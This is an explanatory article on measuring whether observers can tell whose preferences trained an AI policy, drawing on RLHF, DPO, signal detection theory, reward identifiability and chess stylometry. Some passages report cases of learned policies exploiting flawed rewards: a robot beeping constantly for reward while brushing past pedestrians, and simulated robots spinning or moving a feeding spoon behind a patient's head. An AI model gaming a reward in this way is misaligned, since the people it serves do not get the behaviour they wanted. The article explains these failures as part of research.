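# Can observers tell whose preferences trained an AI policy?

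## What the test asks and how it is scored

People increasingly train software by judging its output. Someone compares two answers, routes or summaries, picks the better one, and does this a few hundred or a few thousand times. A training procedure then uses the choices to produce a system that acts on its own. When all the choices come from one person, the system should behave as that person would want, including in situations that never came up in training. Preference fidelity is the degree to which it does. It is hard to measure directly because nobody can write down everything they want. A discrimination test measures it indirectly. Observers see what the system does and try to tell whose preferences trained it. If they can, training presumably preserved some of that person's preferences.

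For example, Ana and Ben each train a delivery robot for the same pavements. Ana wants hers to keep well away from pedestrians, while Ben wants his to deliver parcels quickly.

### How choices become a policy

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a function from observations to actions, computed by a neural network. For a delivery robot, the observation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheels. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the policy gives a probability to every possible reply.

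Preferences usually enter training as comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The method is appealing because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or define one. Likewise, Ana can pick the clip she likes better without specifying a distance in centimetres, but her answer doesn't record which part of the clip she liked.

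A robot learning by trial and error needs far more feedback than Ana has time to give, so the next step builds a stand-in for her. This is the reward model, a second network that gives each moment of a clip a number. The numbers add up to a score for the clip, and a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a prediction:

P(Ana prefers clip 1) = exp(score 1) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2))

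Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit Ana's recorded choices. In reinforcement learning, the robot then tries different behaviours, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards those that scored well. For language models, training usually also subtracts a penalty from the score for moving away from the model's starting behaviour.

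Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets from comparisons to policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal (high reward, little drift) and show that the best policy for any given reward has a known mathematical form. Turned around, that form lets one read a reward off the policy itself: β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the trained policy gives to a response, π_ref is the probability the starting policy gave it, and β sets how strongly training penalises drift. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that a programmer can minimise directly on the comparisons:

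loss = −log σ(β·log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the starting policy takes the wide and narrow routes equally often, and the trained one takes the wide route 80% of the time. With β at 1, the formula gives an 80% chance that Ana prefers the wide route. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updates are largest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order.

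Most systems trained in these ways don't reflect any one person's preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists a step between the choices and the training in which developers merge several annotators' verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Training a policy for Ana alone skips that step, which can make a large difference. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), one reward model shared by all users agreed with 54.7% of the comparisons held back from training in a task called MO-Reacher, while the paper's personalised method agreed with 93.0%. A rival method that also used the annotators' identities agreed with only 52.0%, so keeping people's data separate doesn't guarantee learning what each of them wants.

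### Person or machine, whose, and how well

Someone watching Ana's robot go by might wonder whether a person is steering it remotely. This is the question in the Turing test, which concerns how human the behaviour looks. A robot could pass for human-driven without driving like any particular person, and Ana's robot could do exactly what she wants while moving in a plainly mechanical way.

The observer might instead wonder whether the robot was trained on Ana's preferences or Ben's. This is attribution, which a discrimination test measures. People seem willing to read aims into a machine's movements. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watching agents during reinforcement learning made 23 remarks about the agents' goals, such as "It is trying to avoid the ice". Those goals didn't come from any particular person's preferences, so observers could not attribute them to anyone. By contrast,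 in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model on the labels and written explanations of each of four annotators. They then used a classifier and an LLM judge (a large language model standing in for a human observer) to identify which annotator each output resembled.

Ana herself cares about whether the robot does what she wants. Only this question is about preference fidelity, and Ana is the obvious person to ask. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), ten people taught a robot by answering questions that each offered two possible movements, then watched what it had learned and rated whether it matched what they had originally wanted. Substitutes for the user have done badly so far. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised replies reached a correlation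 of only about 0.3 with those ratings, and the stronger LLM judges did about as well.

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) describes an early robotics experiment in which five users trained a robot arm to move groceries at a checkout by correcting its proposed movements. Each user then scored the results of their own training and of everyone else's on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for users' own results and 3.56 for other people's. Two of the five users gave the others' robots the higher score, and one of them rated their own at 3.0 and the others' at 3.7. The paper gives an average difference of 0.6, which matches the average gap when direction is ignored. When direction is counted, users' own robots lead by only 0.24. With five users, the experiment is weak evidence about fidelity, and it did not ask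 anyone to guess whose robot was whose.

### Why a recognisable robot may be a bad one

Suppose the robot happened to beep in many of the clips Ana preferred, perhaps because the prototype that kept its distance from people also had a noisy sensor. Her choices don't include her reasons, so the reward model gives the beeping some of the credit that belongs to keeping its distance. During reinforcement learning, the robot learns that beeping is an easier way to earn reward than taking a detour. The finished robot beeps constantly and brushes past people, yet observers who have heard a few samples identify it every time. The beep is a surface marker, a feature that reveals the source without expressing a preference, and one such marker can be enough to bring attribution accuracy to 100%.

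Developers of personalised systems do guard against this. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to propose research ideas to one researcher's taste. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral wording, so that persuasive phrasing alone earns no reward. *TIGER* also penalises excessive length, since a policy might otherwise earn reward just by writing more.

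Observers can also score poorly when both robots follow their owners' preferences perfectly. On an empty street, Ana and Ben both want the shortest safe way to the door, so their robots will drive alike. Both owners would be content, but observers could only guess which robot was whose and would score 50%.

Real preferences often overlap in this way. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the reply that suits a given user. Models with no information about the user picked correctly 70–75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, because most users want clear structure and advice they can act on. A model given each user's actual criteria reached 98–99%. The gap of more than 20 points reflects preferences specific to each user, which are all that a discrimination test can use.

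Gu and colleagues, for example, collected ratings from several AI models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and trained a reward model on each set. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings put 91.7% of idea pairs in the same order as Haiku, and the one trained on Gemini's ratings matched Haiku's order on 90.7% of the same pairs. Policies that faithfully followed these two sets of preferences would be very hard to tell apart, and this would not mean that the training had failed.

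So accuracy near chance can mean that training failed or that the sources agree, and high accuracy can mean that the policy follows its source's preferences or that a signal such as a beep identifies the source. The tester can reduce this ambiguity by picking street corners where Ana and Ben would choose differently, but can't remove it entirely, because there are limits to what anyone can infer about preferences from behaviour.

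### Ways of putting the question

The simplest format is two-way forced choice. The observer sees two clips of the same corner, one from each robot, and must say which is Ana's, with no option to answer "I don't know". Another format shows a single clip and asks "Ana or Ben?". People often use the same name for both formats, but their scores are calculated differently, as shown below. In both, the observer needs some information about Ana. A tester can describe what Ana wants, play samples of Ana steering the robot by remote control, or recruit her friends. An observer who has samples can succeed by matching the beep alone, but the beep doesn't help an observer who has only a description ("she likes to keep her distance"), unless someone has mentioned it.

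In k-way attribution, the observer picks from k candidates. Chen and colleagues gave their LLM judge one machine-written explanation and the explanations that all four human annotators wrote for the same item. The judge chose the human explanation that matched most closely, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

In a ranking test, the observer orders all the candidates from most to least likely. This gives partial credit for near misses, which is useful when there are dozens of candidates and a correct first guess is rare. The tester can report the true source's average position (2.5 for random guessing among four candidates) or how often it ranks in the top few.

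Whatever the format, the full table of sources against guesses is useful because a single percentage can leave out a lot. Suppose a third person, Cleo, also trains a robot, and observers judge 100 clips of each robot. The numbers are invented.

| | Guessed Ana | Guessed Ben | Guessed Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's robot | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben's robot | 10 | 46 | 44 |
| Cleo's robot | 10 | 44 | 46 |

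Observers can identify Ana's robot but are close to guessing between Ben's and Cleo's. The overall accuracy of 59%, against a chance rate of 33%, does not show this difference. The columns also help detect observers who give the same answer regardless of the clip. An observer who always answers "Ana" gets all of Ana's clips right, and the lack of skill can be seen only from the rows for Ben and Cleo.

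### Reading the score

With k equally likely candidates, the chance rate is 1/k on average, but any actual run of guesses will scatter around it. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020) point out in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, that 1/k by itself is the right yardstick only for a single trial. For several trials, one should use the binomial distribution to work out how often pure guessing would produce a given score. Someone guessing through 30 two-way trials will get 20 or more right about 5% of the time, and 19 or more right about 10% of the time. A score of 19 out of 30 (63%) is therefore weak evidence that the observer noticed anything.

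A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty in the form of a range. For 68 correct answers out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 76%, which is well above 50%. For 17 out of 25, also 68%, it runs from 48% to 83%, which includes 50%, so guessing could still explain the result.

Scores are read on a scale from chance to the human ceiling, which is the accuracy observers reach when they judge the people's own behaviour instead of the policies'. The ceiling is rarely 100%, because people are not perfectly recognisable either. Suppose observers can tell Ana and Ben apart 75% of the time when the two steer the robots themselves by remote control. A score of 68% for the trained robots then looks rather good, because it covers 18 of the 25 points between chance (50%) and the ceiling. If the ceiling were 95%, the same score would cover only 18 of 45 points, and most of what distinguishes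 Ana from Ben would have been lost.

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a score for their annotator models. The score is 0 when a classifier rates outputs made for an annotator as no more typical of that annotator than outputs made for other people, and 1 when it rates them as typical as the annotator's own writing. It exceeds 1 when a policy is easier to recognise than its source. Such a policy is something of a caricature, and they warn against treating the higher score as a sign of greater authenticity. Ana's beeping robot would score above 1, because it is recognised as hers 75% of the time when she steers and nearly 100% of the time when the policy does.

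Percentages are also hard to compare across formats, since 44% is below chance with two candidates but well above chance with four. Signal detection theory provides a common scale, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. The theory assumes that each clip strikes the observer as more or less Ana-like, and that this impression varies from clip to clip along a bell curve. The sensitivity index, d' (said "d-prime"), is how far the average impression for clips from Ana's robot lies above the average for clips from Ben's, measured in standard deviations of the impressions. It is 0 when the observer can't tell the robots apart.

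In two-way forced choice with a clip from each robot, the observer picks whichever seems more Ana-like. The answer is right whenever the difference between the two impressions points the correct way. That difference averages d', and because it combines two noisy impressions its standard deviation is √2. The proportion correct is therefore the area of a standard bell curve to the left of d'/√2. Solving for the index gives

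d' = √2·z(proportion correct)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the bell curve. For 68% correct, z is 0.468 and d' comes to about 0.66. The two robots' clips, in other words, strike the observer as about two thirds of a standard deviation apart, so the curves overlap heavily. With 100 trials the interval around that figure runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.0.

When the observer sees one clip at a time, the multiplier is 2 instead of √2 because the observer has only one impression to judge from. The same 68% then corresponds to a d' of 0.94. *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1* uses this conversion for a detection task with monkeys. A result of "68% in a two-way test" is therefore ambiguous without the number of clips shown at once. Both formulas also assume that the observer doesn't favour either answer, but Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory*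 that people often favour the first or the second item regardless of its content.

There is no such simple formula for more than two candidates, but a computer can calculate expected accuracy from the same assumptions. If an observer with a d' of 0.66 has to find Ana's clip among several, and the other robots' clips are all equally unlike hers, expected accuracy is 68% with two clips, about 44% with four and about 24% with ten. Accuracy falls because there are more wrong clips to choose from, even though the observer's d' is the same.

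### How close existing experiments come

In the full version of the test, each policy learns from one named person's comparisons, and human observers see the policies' behaviour and say whose comparisons trained each one. Ideally, the people concerned also judge whether their own policy suits them. No published study seems to combine all of this, at least among machine-learning preprints, but the experiments in the following sections each cover a part. Work on chess and on authorship attributes people's own moves and prose, mostly with classifiers. Studies that model single annotators add separate training for each source but still use machines for attribution. In studies of game characters and of driving, humans judge style, and in studies that model one person, the judges include friends and experts who know the original. Chen and colleagues suggest having people familiar with the annotator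 test their annotator models, but put this off because of the consent and privacy problems it would raise.

The research-idea experiment by Gu and colleagues probably comes closest to the full test. Two PhD students and three AI models each rated 2,000 research ideas on a five-point scale, with the AI models using a more detailed rubric. The researchers then trained a separate reward model and policy for each rater. In a swap test, each AI rater compared ideas from its own policy with ideas from a policy trained for another AI rater. The raters chose their own policy's idea in 128 of 180 comparisons, or 71%. The results varied by pair. Gemini preferred its own policy's idea to that of GPT-5.6 Terra's policy in 29 of 30 comparisons, while Gemini and Haiku, whose preferences are nearly the same, each preferred their own policy's idea to the other's in only 19 of 30.

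This tests fidelity, and does so better than a comparison with an unrelated system would, because the competing policy had the same kind of training and differed mainly in whose taste it served. It does not test attribution, because the question was "which idea do you prefer?". The human part of the test is weaker because the students compared their own policy only with GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. One student preferred their own policy's ideas in 19 of 30 cases, and the other did in 17. Guessing would produce a score of at least 19 10% of the time, and at least 17 29% of the time. Even a clear win would not have shown whether the policy had learned the student's taste or had simply become better at proposing research ideas. Neither student judged ideas from the other's policy, and nobody asked them to say which ideas came from their own.

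## When behaviour cannot reveal whose preferences shaped it

A low score in a discrimination test can come from inattentive observers or too few trials, which a tester can address, but it can also have causes that a tester can't address. Ana's and Ben's robots drove alike on an empty street because their owners wanted the same thing there, but robots can also behave identically when their owners want different things.

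### The most any observer can achieve

Suppose Ana's robot takes the wide path in 60% of its encounters with pedestrians, and Ben's takes it in 40%. If the robots differ in no other way, an observer who sees one encounter can do no better than to guess "Ana" for the wide path and "Ben" for the narrow one, which is right 60% of the time.

The general rule uses the total variation distance, which *Mimic and Classify* (2018) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of outcomes. Here the wide path has a probability of 0.6 for one robot and 0.4 for the other, so the distance is 0.2. It is 0 when the sources behave identically and 1 when their behaviour never overlaps. For two equally likely sources,

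best accuracy = 1/2 + (total variation distance)/2

To see why, let A be all the behaviour that is more probable for Ana's robot than for Ben's. The best observer answers "Ana" whenever the clip falls in A, and "Ben" otherwise. This observer is right about a share P(A | Ana) of Ana's clips and a share 1 − P(A | Ben) of Ben's. Half the clips come from each robot, so the observer's overall accuracy is the average of these shares, which is 1/2 plus half the difference P(A | Ana) − P(A | Ben). That difference is the total variation distance.

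More encounters help, often a great deal. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the bound for any number of samples, using the distance between whole sets of observations. Given 25 independent encounters, the best observer counts the wide paths and answers "Ana" at 13 or more. This observer is right about 85% of the time, and about 98% of the time with 101 encounters. These figures assume that the encounters are independent. An observer may learn little more from 25 clips from the same corner on the same afternoon than from one. If the distance for a single encounter is 0, the observer is still right only 50% of the time after a thousand independent encounters.

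Actual observers may fall short of the bound, so a poor score doesn't show that the robots are alike. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses the formula in reverse: the distance must be at least 1 minus twice the observer's error rate. Sampling error aside, 68% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.36. An accuracy of 50% implies only that the distance is at least 0, which is always true. Differences in surface markers, such as the beep, also contribute to the distance.

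### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each step, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, such as 2, multiplies every total by that number and so doesn't change the policy's decisions.

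Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change that also leaves the best policy alone. Pick any number Φ for each situation, with 0 for situations that end the task, and set

new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

In a small example with γ = 0.9, the robot starts at a gate and reaches the door by either the wide path or the narrow one. Φ is 10 on the narrow path and 0 everywhere else.

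| Step | Ana's reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to wide path | 0 | 0 |
| Wide path to door | 10 | 10 |
| Gate to narrow path | −5 | 4 |
| Narrow path to door | 10 | 0 |
| Discounted total, wide route | 9 | 9 |
| Discounted total, narrow route | 4 | 4 |

The two columns have the same totals, although their individual steps seem to reflect different people's wishes. Ana takes away 5 points for squeezing past pedestrians, while the reshaped reward gives 4, but the robot loses the added points at the door. The wide route therefore wins under both. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved that shaping never changes the optimal policy, and that any other change except positive scaling can, unless one assumes more about the environment. If an agent favours better actions without always taking the best one, its behaviour also identifies the reward only up to this kind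 of shaping, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

Shaping is fairly harmless for a discrimination test, because people whose rewards differ only in this way would be happy with the same robot. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse ambiguity. When a step can end in several ways, the optimal policy depends only on the step's average reward. Suppose pedestrians make room for the robot half the time when it leaves the kerb. Ana gives 2 points if they do and −2 if they don't, while someone with the opposite taste gives −2 if they do and 2 if they don't. The step averages 0 for both people, so their robots treat it alike. On a street where nobody ever makes room, the step is worth −2 to Ana and 2 to the other person.

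Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training fixes only the averages, then wherever the odds of a step's outcomes differ in the new environment, the learned reward for that step could be anything. The result assumes that rewards can vary with where a step ends. It concerns only what the data guarantee, so a particular learning algorithm may do better by luck or good design.

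The main reason to learn someone's preferences is to predict what they will do in new situations, since a record of their behaviour is enough to predict what they will do in familiar ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data are of little help in predicting the effect of a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated what car buyers want and simulated the tax change. Their survey covers such work in economics and its counterpart in machine learning, and both fields face the problem that several rewards explain the same behaviour.

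The comparisons Ana made in training can contain more information than her robot's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of clip fragments would determine the reward for every possible step if her errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. How often she contradicts herself about a pair then shows how close she rates the two clips. Someone watching the finished robot sees only its behaviour, which lacks much of that detail.

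### Preferences, beliefs and mistakes

So far the robot has pursued its reward perfectly. People don't, and they also act on beliefs that may be wrong.

In a hand of poker, Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two particular cards that complete a straight flush. Bob has raised, and she can call or fold. If she wants money and thinks he is bluffing, she calls. But if she would rather go home with Bob than win the pot, and thinks winning would put him in a good mood, she calls if she believes he does have the cards. Folding also has two explanations. Her action rules out some combinations of belief and desire without settling either one. Asking her may not help, since she has reasons to lie about both.

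Watching Alice play more hands, or giving her a wider choice of bets, would rule out some explanations of her play, but it would also allow more theories about what she believes and wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and blunders. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Alice might want nothing and simply act this way, she might want to do exactly what she does and be perfectly rational, or she might hate what she does and always pick the worst option. All three explanations predict her behaviour equally well, and watching her in more environments won't necessarily show which is right.

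Choosing the simplest explanation may not pick out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The silly explanations are very simple by this measure, because a programmer can build each of them from the behaviour itself with a little extra code. A sensible explanation has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make it longer, though they don't prove it. They do show that reversing both the reward and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite while adding almost nothing to its length.

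People infer each other's aims every day, and usually agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable decision. They argue that observation alone could not have supplied these assumptions. Human observers will bring the same assumptions to Ana's robot, but its mistakes may not resemble a person's.

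A similar problem arises for beliefs even when the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works in ordinary patients. Observers want to predict what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier observations. In one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system's past behaviour doesn't reveal which model it uses, so observers can't predict which treatment it would choose. The paper also works out when observers can rule out a decision, which is easier if conditions like the new ones were common in the data.

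Observers can still attribute a robot to the person who trained it, but they cannot infer preference fidelity from a correct attribution. An observer who has watched Ana steer can match her robot to her without knowing whether she avoids people out of courtesy or because she thinks the middle of the pavement is icy. If ice was her reason and it melts, a robot that learned her detours as a preference for staying near walls will keep making them, and observers will still recognise it as hers even though she no longer wants the detours.

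### Situations that separate people

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that preferences are easier to infer from decisions made under uncertainty. It gives the examples of quarantining travellers and convicting defendants. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, and hardly anyone would acquit a defendant who has confessed and faces irrefutable evidence, so observers learn nothing about a person's preferences from these decisions. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the person making it weighs public health against personal freedom. If the evidence against the defendant is circumstantial, it depends on how that person weighs jailing the innocent against freeing the guilty.

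In the model, quarantining a healthy traveller has a loss of c, and missing an infected one has a loss of 1 − c. The best rule is to quarantine whenever the probability of infection is at least c. This threshold is the preference, and an observer can infer it from the probability at which decisions switch.

Suppose one official has a threshold of 10% and another has 40%. They disagree only about travellers whose risk lies between those thresholds. If 30% of travellers are in that range, the total variation distance is 0.3, and an observer who sees one traveller and one decision can correctly identify the official at most 65% of the time. With the same two officials, that figure falls to 50% if every traveller is outside that range and rises to 100% if every traveller is within it.

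Laidlaw and Russell also calculate that an observer needs at most log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions to estimate the threshold to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If cases are spread evenly from 0% to 100% risk, 74 decisions are enough to locate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. If there are no uncertain cases, the observer can't locate the threshold this precisely from any number of decisions.

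The method can work despite some kinds of bad judgement, such as when a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But it assumes that the observer knows how likely infection or illness is in each case, which is rarely true.

### Rewards that fit the comparisons and fail in use

Training data can have the same weakness as a badly chosen test. When the clips Ana preferred also tended to contain beeping, more clips of the same kind would not have shown whether she liked the beeping or something else about the clips. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) proposes collecting people's reasons along with their choices, which reduced this kind of confusion in its experiments.

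In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage such confusion can do. They generated comparisons from a known reward so they could check the result against it. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward.

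| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned rewards scored these policies above competent ones, so the fault was in the rewards rather than the reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. A tester who checked only whether each reward model agreed with its source on familiar clips would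 have passed all three reward models.

This kind of confusion can also arise when the reward is clear. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. The agent earned a point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies on a second goal or the same one again, for 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 for a wider analysis that included decoy objects.

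In the training mazes, an agent that heads for anything red and one that heads for any cross behave identically. To tell them apart, Brown and Young offered each agent two objects at once and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes absent from training, and ran 100 mazes per pairing. Overall, shape mattered more than colour. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red.

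The choices were also surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's pairings to give each object a score, like a chess rating. The scores predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties. The training reward favoured neither colour nor shape, but an observer who saw an agent reliably choose blue crosses over red rings might well conclude that its trainer cared about shape. Brown and Young attributed the bias towards shape to the type of neural network they used.

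Agents also kept a preference for features of their first goal after training on a second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could change the final preferences considerably. So if Ana's and Ben's robots started from different policies, observers who tell the robots apart might be detecting that difference rather than a difference between Ana's and Ben's preferences. Brown and Young used one kind of network in simple mazes, with one random seed per agent, so the particular preferences they found may not carry over to other systems.

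### Whether there is a stable preference to find

All this assumes that Ana has a preference for the robot to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who rate AI output often have no such preference. They looked for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to the same or very similar material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by 15 points or more. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

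In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%. That overstates the problem, because four of the seven request pairs behind it differed in meaning. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

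Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. Inconsistent annotators also tend to judge differently. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Pooling many annotators can average out random inconsistency, but this doesn't help a policy trained on Ana's preferences alone.

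People's comparisons are also inconsistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people compared pairs of chatbot replies and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had first called one reply slightly better. The sample is small, but the 68% figure suggests how often a policy could match people's answers. Suppose each person has a lasting preference on every pair and gives the matching answer with probability p, independently each time. Two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. A policy that always followed these lasting preferences would still disagree with one answer in five.

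The same number could also mean that people have firm views on some pairs and none on others. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that repeated judgements from the same person are also needed to tell lasting disagreement between people from noise. Suppose anonymous annotators split evenly between two replies. They may all be choosing at random, or half may always prefer the first reply and half the second. They may also all be indifferent, with no option to say so. The data look the same in all three cases, however many annotators there are.

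If the same people answer twice, coin-tossers contradict themselves half the time and people with fixed views never do. Saravanan and colleagues show that the lasting part of the disagreement is

lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves)

on a scale where 0 means pure noise and 1 means two equal and immovable camps. If half the annotators lean each way and each follows their lean 80% of the time, different people disagree in 50% of cases and people disagree with themselves in 32%, so the result is 0.36. An option to abstain is needed to detect indifference. The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so someone who remembers what they said last time will look more decided than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data.

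Ana and Ben should therefore each judge some of the same pairs of clips twice. If Ana disagrees with herself as often as she disagrees with Ben, there is no sign of a lasting difference for their robots to express. If she is consistent, the reason could still be something other than a preference. If she always picks the clip on the left when she is tired, she may do so again the next time she sees the pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models each choice as a mixture of reward, attention and default habits, and proves that comparisons alone can't separate them, however many there are.

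## Identifying chess players from their moves

An observer of a chess game has only the list of moves to go by. The rules give both players the same options, so only their choices can identify them. Online chess sites also hold thousands of games by the same people. Chess has therefore become the clearest case of software identifying people from their decisions alone. Researchers call this behavioural stylometry, after the much older practice of identifying authors from their prose.

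### How games become a vector

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built a system that represents each player as a vector, or list of numbers. For each move, a neural network condenses the board positions before and after it into 320 numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then combines the results for all the player's moves in a game, in order, into a vector of 512 numbers. The system averages these vectors across all the player's games. To identify an unknown player, it makes a vector from their games in the same way and picks the candidate whose vector points in the most similar direction.

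The network learns to recognise style by comparing games, without being given a definition of style. Each round of training uses 20 games by each of 40 players. Training moves each game's vector towards the average vector of the same player's other games and away from the averages for the other 39 players. The training set had 63.7 million games by 16,181 amateurs on Lichess, a free chess site. After training, the system can identify players who weren't in the training set, given some labelled games by each.

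The main test used 578 such players. For each one, the system received 100 unlabelled games and had to identify the player from among 2,844 candidates, using 100 other, labelled games by each candidate. It was right 98% of the time, whereas a random guess would have a 1 in 2,844 chance of being right.

Much of that success comes from openings. Many players learn a few openings by heart and repeat them for years, and a crude method that used only a player's first five moves in each game scored 93%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore discarded everything before move 15 in their other tests. The crude method, using the five moves after that point, fell to 24%, while the full system scored 86%.

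| Test of the vector system | Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole games | 2,844 | 98% |
| From move 15 | 2,844 | 86% |
| From move 15, including less active players | 41,184 | 54% |
| From move 15, top-ranked players only | 2,157 | 31% |

Accuracy rises steeply with the number of games and levels off at around 50 per player. The system scored low on top players, possibly because it had trained only on amateurs and because strong players tend to agree on the best move.

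Cutting the opening moves doesn't remove the effects of the opening, because the first few moves largely settle where the pawns stand, which shapes play long after move 15. Even with the openings cut, top players with the same favourite first move ended up close together. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the two sets of games from one player were as far apart as the games of two different players. So someone who takes up a new first move can become hard to recognise, even though they presumably want the same things from chess as before.

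### Models that predict one player's moves

The vector system can recognise Ana's games but can't play like her. Models derived from Maia are closer to a policy. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network trained to predict the move a person of a given strength would make, rather than the best move. Unlike most chess engines, Maia doesn't search through future positions, because searching made its predictions of human moves worse.

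In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) further trained a separate copy of Maia on the games of each of 400 amateurs. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best-matching version of Maia. This required many games per player. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for players with 40,000 games and from 53.2% to 55.0% for those with 5,000. With only 1,000 games, personal training made the predictions worse.

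Each model was also about 4 to 5 points more accurate at predicting its own player's moves than other players' moves. A simple way to identify an unknown player is therefore to run all 400 models on that player's games and choose the one with the most correct predictions.

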